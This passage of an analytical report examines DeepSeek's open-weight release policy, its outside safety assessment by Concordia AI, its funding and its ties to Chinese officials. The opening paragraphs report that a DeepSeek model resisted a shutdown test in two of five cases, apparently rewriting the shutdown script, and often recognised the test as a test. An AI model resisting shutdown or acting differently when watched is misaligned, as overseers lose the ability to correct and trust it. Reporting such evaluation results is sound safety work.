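Concordia AI found that the model had little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods, which is one reason not to read the 40% as a sign that it is about to escape. Another is that the model often showed signs of recognising the shutdown test as a test, so Concordia AI advises caution with the result. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual, or it may treat the script as another obstacle in a puzzle and rewrite it when it otherwise would not.

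The result also shows that the tiers can miss a problem. Liu describes them as a ranking by ability, and this model's ability to evade control is low by current standards. It could therefore be rated L1 for loss of control even though it resists shutdown in two out of five cases. Because the tier would not reflect that resistance, DeepSeek's evaluators would have to catch it when they consider the model's tendencies.

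DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI states that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, could not change or veto the findings, and agreed the fee in advance. The unflattering results make that easier to believe. But DeepSeek now relies on Concordia AI for outside testing and, in part, for its red lines, so a risk that Concordia AI overlooks could be missing from both.

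### Can anyone hold DeepSeek to it?

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to decide whether a model has reached a tier or a red line, and ChinaTechNews points out that the company gives no fixed numerical limits. Without them, the decision depends heavily on how the experts compare models. A model might beat the best open one at finding software flaws but do worse at exploiting them, and a committee that wanted to release it could give more weight to the second test. Fixed limits also have problems, because developers can train for a particular test and a score that indicates danger this year may be ordinary next year.

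Outsiders will see some of the reasoning. Cheng reports that in each new model card or technical report, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give its reasons for release. That would be a large improvement on V4's original card, which had no safety results. For an L3 model, though, the decisive evidence is the margin between its remaining risk and the red line. DeepSeek promises only to record that margin internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

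Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could be dangerous. DeepSeek could show the analysis to an outside reviewer in confidence instead of publishing it. Without such a check, the public has to trust a company that had earlier completed an evaluation of severe risks and published nothing about it, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited by Chang.

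The policy is also DeepSeek's own, and DeepSeek can change it, though whether the Chinese authorities influenced it is a separate question. Liu doubts that companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with profit. In DeepSeek's case, safety and profit could also both favor withholding a model. If DeepSeek keeps its best model's weights private, anyone who wants to use that model has to pay DeepSeek, and no other host can offer it for less. DeepSeek might therefore withhold a future model for safety or for profit, and outsiders could not use an unpublished safety analysis to tell which.

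One of the listed safeguards already looks weak. Cheng reports that licences and terms of use are supposed to cover the harms in all four risk areas, but the MIT licence does not.

DeepSeek weighs these weaknesses against the benefits of open release. Cheng lists faster research, economic growth, outside scrutiny of how models behave, and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines. DeepSeek also argues that society depends less on any single system when defenders can adapt open models to their own needs. ChinaTechNews gives the examples of security teams that run a model locally and volunteers who use open weights to build safety tools.

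DeepSeek applies the same three tiers to cyberattacks and biology, but the argument about defenders is strongest for cyberattacks and much weaker for biology. A hospital can use a model to find and patch holes in its own software, perhaps without sending its code to a foreign company. It has to patch them before an attacker uses one, which is a good reason to release a powerful model in stages, starting with defenders. In biology, a model might shorten the work of making a pathogen, but a vaccine still has to go through trials and be manufactured, and a model can't speed up those steps nearly as much.

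## Do DeepSeek's releases reflect its own choices or state direction?

The Chinese government regulates DeepSeek's chatbot, the premier has asked Liang for his views, and state-owned companies bought into the business in 2026. None of this shows who decides whether to publish a model's weights, because a government can influence a company in several ways:

- Direction means that officials tell DeepSeek to publish a model, or not to.
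- Permission means that officials could stop a release but let it go ahead.
- Encouragement means that officials reward openness with praise, money or access and leave the decision to the company.
- Anticipation means that the company guesses what officials want and acts on the guess without an instruction.

No order to DeepSeek to publish or withhold a model has become public. That is only weak evidence that no order exists, since officials can give instructions by telephone and neither side would gain by disclosing them. The indirect evidence concerns the timing of DeepSeek's decisions, the choices of other Chinese companies, and officials' power over DeepSeek.

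### The meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. That afternoon Liang was in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, speaking at a symposium chaired by Li Qiang, China's premier. According to Geopolitechs, he was the only attendee from a company that builds large language models.

The premier holds this symposium every year to hear comments from people outside government on the draft work report, which the government presents to the national legislature each spring. China Daily's *Premier chairs symposium to gather insights on draft Government Work Report* (2025) says that the legislature would consider this report in March. Nine people spoke, including a university's Party secretary, a banker, a hospital's deputy director and an Olympic gymnast. The official account in CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions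 on draft govt work report* (2025) covers economic policy and briefly mentions technological innovation, but doesn't mention AI models or open release. It also leaves out what each speaker said, so outsiders can't rule out that someone discussed DeepSeek privately.

The afternoon conversation can't have caused R1's release, which came at noon. But the invitation must have come earlier, and it may have affected the date, either because officials wanted something to celebrate or because Liang wanted something to show. Still, anyone who had followed the company would have expected it to publish R1, because Liang had promised the previous July not to go closed and DeepSeek had already published V3's weights in December.

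The meeting could still have influenced what DeepSeek did afterwards. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* interpreted the invitation as political recognition, which can bring state investment and contracts but also scrutiny. It mentioned a "golden share", a small state holding that carries special rights, as one possible burden. In February 2025 Liang also attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and the heads of private companies, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, which cited a social media account run by the state broadcaster. Liang was not among the six speakers named by state media, who included the heads of Huawei and Xiaomi.

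These invitations seem to go to whoever is prominent that year, regardless of their company's policy on openness. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, attended the premier's symposium in January 2024, when Baidu kept its leading models closed and he was publicly arguing that closed models were better. In January 2026 the guest from AI was Yan Junjie of MiniMax, which has published model weights. (Zhang, in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, calls Yan only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang, a count that leaves out Li.)

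### What other Chinese companies did

Before R1, Chinese companies differed in how much they published. Baidu kept its best models closed, Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept some of the most capable for its own service, and DeepSeek published its main models. If Beijing had told the industry to publish its models, the companies should have behaved alike.

Chinese developers had practical reasons to want open models. When OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to systems they could download, according to *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. At the time, they mostly used models from the American company Meta.

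After R1, other companies moved towards openness. Baidu announced within weeks that it would publish its next generation of models, and did so that June. Pressure from Beijing could explain this, but so could competition, because it is hard to charge for a closed model when a rival gives away one that is as good. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), concludes that government support played a "substantial role" in the success of Chinese open-weight models, but was not the only cause and may not continue. The support it describes is encouragement for the whole industry.

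The companies later seem to have diverged again. 虎嗅's July 2026 commentary *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* calls DeepSeek the only leading Chinese developer that still keeps to a purely open approach. If that is right, its rivals had begun to hold some models back, which would be surprising if the whole industry were under orders to release openly. Officials might have instructed DeepSeek alone because it is the Chinese developer best known abroad, but then they would have been telling it to do what it was already doing.

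Influence also ran from the company to the government. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. A crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022 was followed by looser rules meant to help China catch up, and DeepSeek started under those rules. Carnegie dates the current period from DeepSeek's breakthrough, which left Beijing more confident about technology while the economy was weak. In January 2025, ChinaTalk still considered it unclear whether regulators preferred open or closed models. DeepSeek had already chosen open release before the government had a clear position to follow.

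### What the law requires and what it exempts

The main Chinese rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. As *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) explains, they cover services offered to the public in China. Article 17 requires services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chatbot plainly could, to undergo safety assessments and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Baidu fully opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in September 2023, after the authorities approved its application.

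The system has since grown. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes one track for algorithms, which focuses on their social effects, and another for large models, which focuses on their technical abilities. In practice, a model must now meet a 2025 national safety standard to be registered. The state therefore directs DeepSeek's hosted service, and the local-law standard in R1's filter is one visible result. But these rules concern what a chatbot tells people in China.

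The law is more lenient toward published weights. In a 2025 article in *Science*, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote that the rules include exemptions for open-source AI and for research, according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news. These exemptions amount to written permission, and they may make openness a little more attractive, since a developer that only publishes weights can avoid some of the paperwork.

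DeepSeek's researchers both praised and criticised the system. By April 2025 the register held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms and was growing by 250 to 300 a month, but applicants who failed often received little explanation. Services must register if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a phrase so vague that a small laboratory may not know whether it is exempt. According to MEXC, the researchers also warned that the open-source exemption could create risks without careful management, and called on leading companies to accept independent verification. DeepSeek benefits from that exemption, so its researchers were not simply arguing in the company's interest.

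The unexplained rejections matter for DeepSeek because it runs a chatbot as well as publishing weights. A regulator who disliked an open release could delay the registration of DeepSeek's next hosted model without giving a reason. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a company could still take the possibility into account.

Some influential technology companies have won changes to draft policies, according to Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, quoted in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. An early draft of the chatbot rules would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values", but officials later softened it. The law has tightened in other ways. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety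 assessments for AI, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

### State money and Liang's control

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders when it released V3 and R1. It first took outside money in 2026, in two rounds. The figures for state investors come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays in Chinese. DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums.

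| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total (yuan) | About 51 billion | 105.5 billion |
| From state investors | About 2% | About 27% |
| From the national AI fund (yuan) | About 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| From Tencent (yuan) | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman (yuan) | 5 billion | 10 billion |

The state investors in the second round, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, together contributed roughly 28 billion yuan. The partnership holding the second-round investors' money owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The state investors' 27% share of that stake amounts to less than 5% of DeepSeek.

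It also carries no votes. Hangzhou Chengce, a firm 99% owned by Liang, manages the partnership. Liu, who examined the company records in November, concluded that Liang still has control even though he no longer appears as a direct partner. Liang had used the same arrangement in the first round, when he also invested about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that leading the round himself would help Liang keep control of the company.

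The national AI fund may be an exception. 郑 reports that it was the only first-round investor outside the non-voting partnership. 虎嗅 writes that the fund has a say on matters of computing power, but also that Liang holds 100% of the votes, and these can't both be strictly true. At the reported valuation of about 330 billion yuan, a billion yuan would buy 0.3% of the company, which is too small a share to block Liang in a vote, though a special right could give the fund more influence than its shares would.

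Liang seems to have dictated terms to his investors, including state ones. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (*STAR Market Daily*, 2026) reports that DeepSeek vetted the people behind the money and turned some away. Investors who asked for better conditions were told the terms were not negotiable. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. If the government were running DeepSeek through its shareholdings, the government would probably have made an exception for its own money.

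The planned stock market listing gives officials more influence over DeepSeek than shares do. 郑 writes that a newspaper has confirmed that DeepSeek hired CITIC Securities, a state-linked investor in the second round, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Liu cites market reports that DeepSeek aims to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The exchange reviews such applications and the national securities regulator must register them, so DeepSeek has good reason to avoid displeasing officials in the meantime.

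### Huawei chips, travel limits and alleged military ties

The most specific claims about official involvement come from three news reports in 2025, all based on anonymous sources. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. Beijing has made domestic chips a priority in response to American export controls, and MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes Huawei as the leader of that effort. According to the *Financial Times*, the training ran into persistent technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

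If the report is accurate, officials do press DeepSeek on important technical decisions. The report also suggests that the company could change course when the officials' preferred option failed. Officials pressed DeepSeek on which chips to buy, where Beijing has a clear industrial policy, but not on whether to publish the result.

In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. The state may have wanted to protect sensitive knowledge. DeepSeek also had its own motive, since rivals wanted its researchers and Liang considers losing staff his greatest risk. If the government did consider DeepSeek's knowledge secret, it is unclear why the company was still publishing its weights and methods.

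The most serious allegation came in June 2025, when an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond the army's use of models that anyone can download. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and the official published no evidence that outsiders could check. If the claim is true, it is serious for anyone who sends data to DeepSeek, but it would not show that the military or anyone else in government decides which weights to release.

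CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having blocked the app or banned it from government devices because of how it handles data. The concern is mainly with the hosted service, which sends users' conversations to DeepSeek, rather than with downloaded weights.

### Who shaped the December 2026 policy?

The ethics committee is the strongest sign of official influence on the policy. China has had trial rules on science and technology ethics review since December 2023, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists them among five sets of Chinese rules relevant to AI. The trial rules call for committees of at least seven people, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee fits that description and has almost the same name, so the company very probably modelled it on the rules.

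DeepSeek's committee does not fully match the one described in the rules. The rules also require members from outside the organisation, but Liu reports that DeepSeek invites them only when necessary. The rules do not require a company to compare its model with the best open and closed ones before publishing the weights. The law can explain why DeepSeek has such a committee, but not why it gave the committee power over open releases.

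DeepSeek's list of dangers also has official precedents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a Chinese governance framework that already named biological, chemical and cyber weapons, loss of human control, and the misuse of open-source models. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write. A company that wanted to show officials it took their concerns seriously would choose much the same list.

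But a company thinking about Europe would make the same choice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, singles out four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four areas are nearly identical, and the company put "systemic risk" in the policy's title. It may have been preparing for European regulators or customers as much as for Chinese ones, though it hasn't given this as its reason.

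Several events could have prompted DeepSeek to publish the policy, and the date alone can't show which did. DeepSeek had recently taken a large amount of state money and reportedly planned to apply for a listing soon afterwards. Concordia AI had published its unflattering assessment about a week earlier. American developers were also becoming more cautious that month. Liu notes that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

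### The best case for each reading

The state could influence DeepSeek's releases without ordering them. Chinese technology companies know from the crackdown that began in 2020 what can happen if they displease Beijing. Open release also suits the government, because it spreads Chinese technology abroad and makes it harder for American companies to charge for theirs. As long as Liang wants what officials want, they have no reason to instruct him, and his independence goes untested. DeepSeek's handling of safety shows signs of caution about displeasing Beijing. Experts cited by Chang say that Beijing's wariness about AI risks leads Chinese companies to keep their evaluations private, which would help explain why DeepSeek reportedly ran one and published nothing.

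DeepSeek's early history suggests that it acted independently. Liang chose openness in 2023, before officials took much notice of the company. He funded it with his hedge fund's money and gave reasons specific to DeepSeek, such as recruitment. Open release also makes it harder for the Chinese government to control what chatbots tell people, which it cares about a great deal, because users can retrain downloaded weights to discuss subjects that the hosted version avoids. Officials designing a release policy around political control would probably not have chosen it.

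The argument for independence is much stronger for V3 and R1 than for anything DeepSeek has released since. In January 2025 the company had no state investors and no listing to protect, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had only just met the premier. By December 2026 it had ties of all these kinds, and the same policy could have resulted from an official instruction, an official hint or Liang's own guess about what officials wanted.
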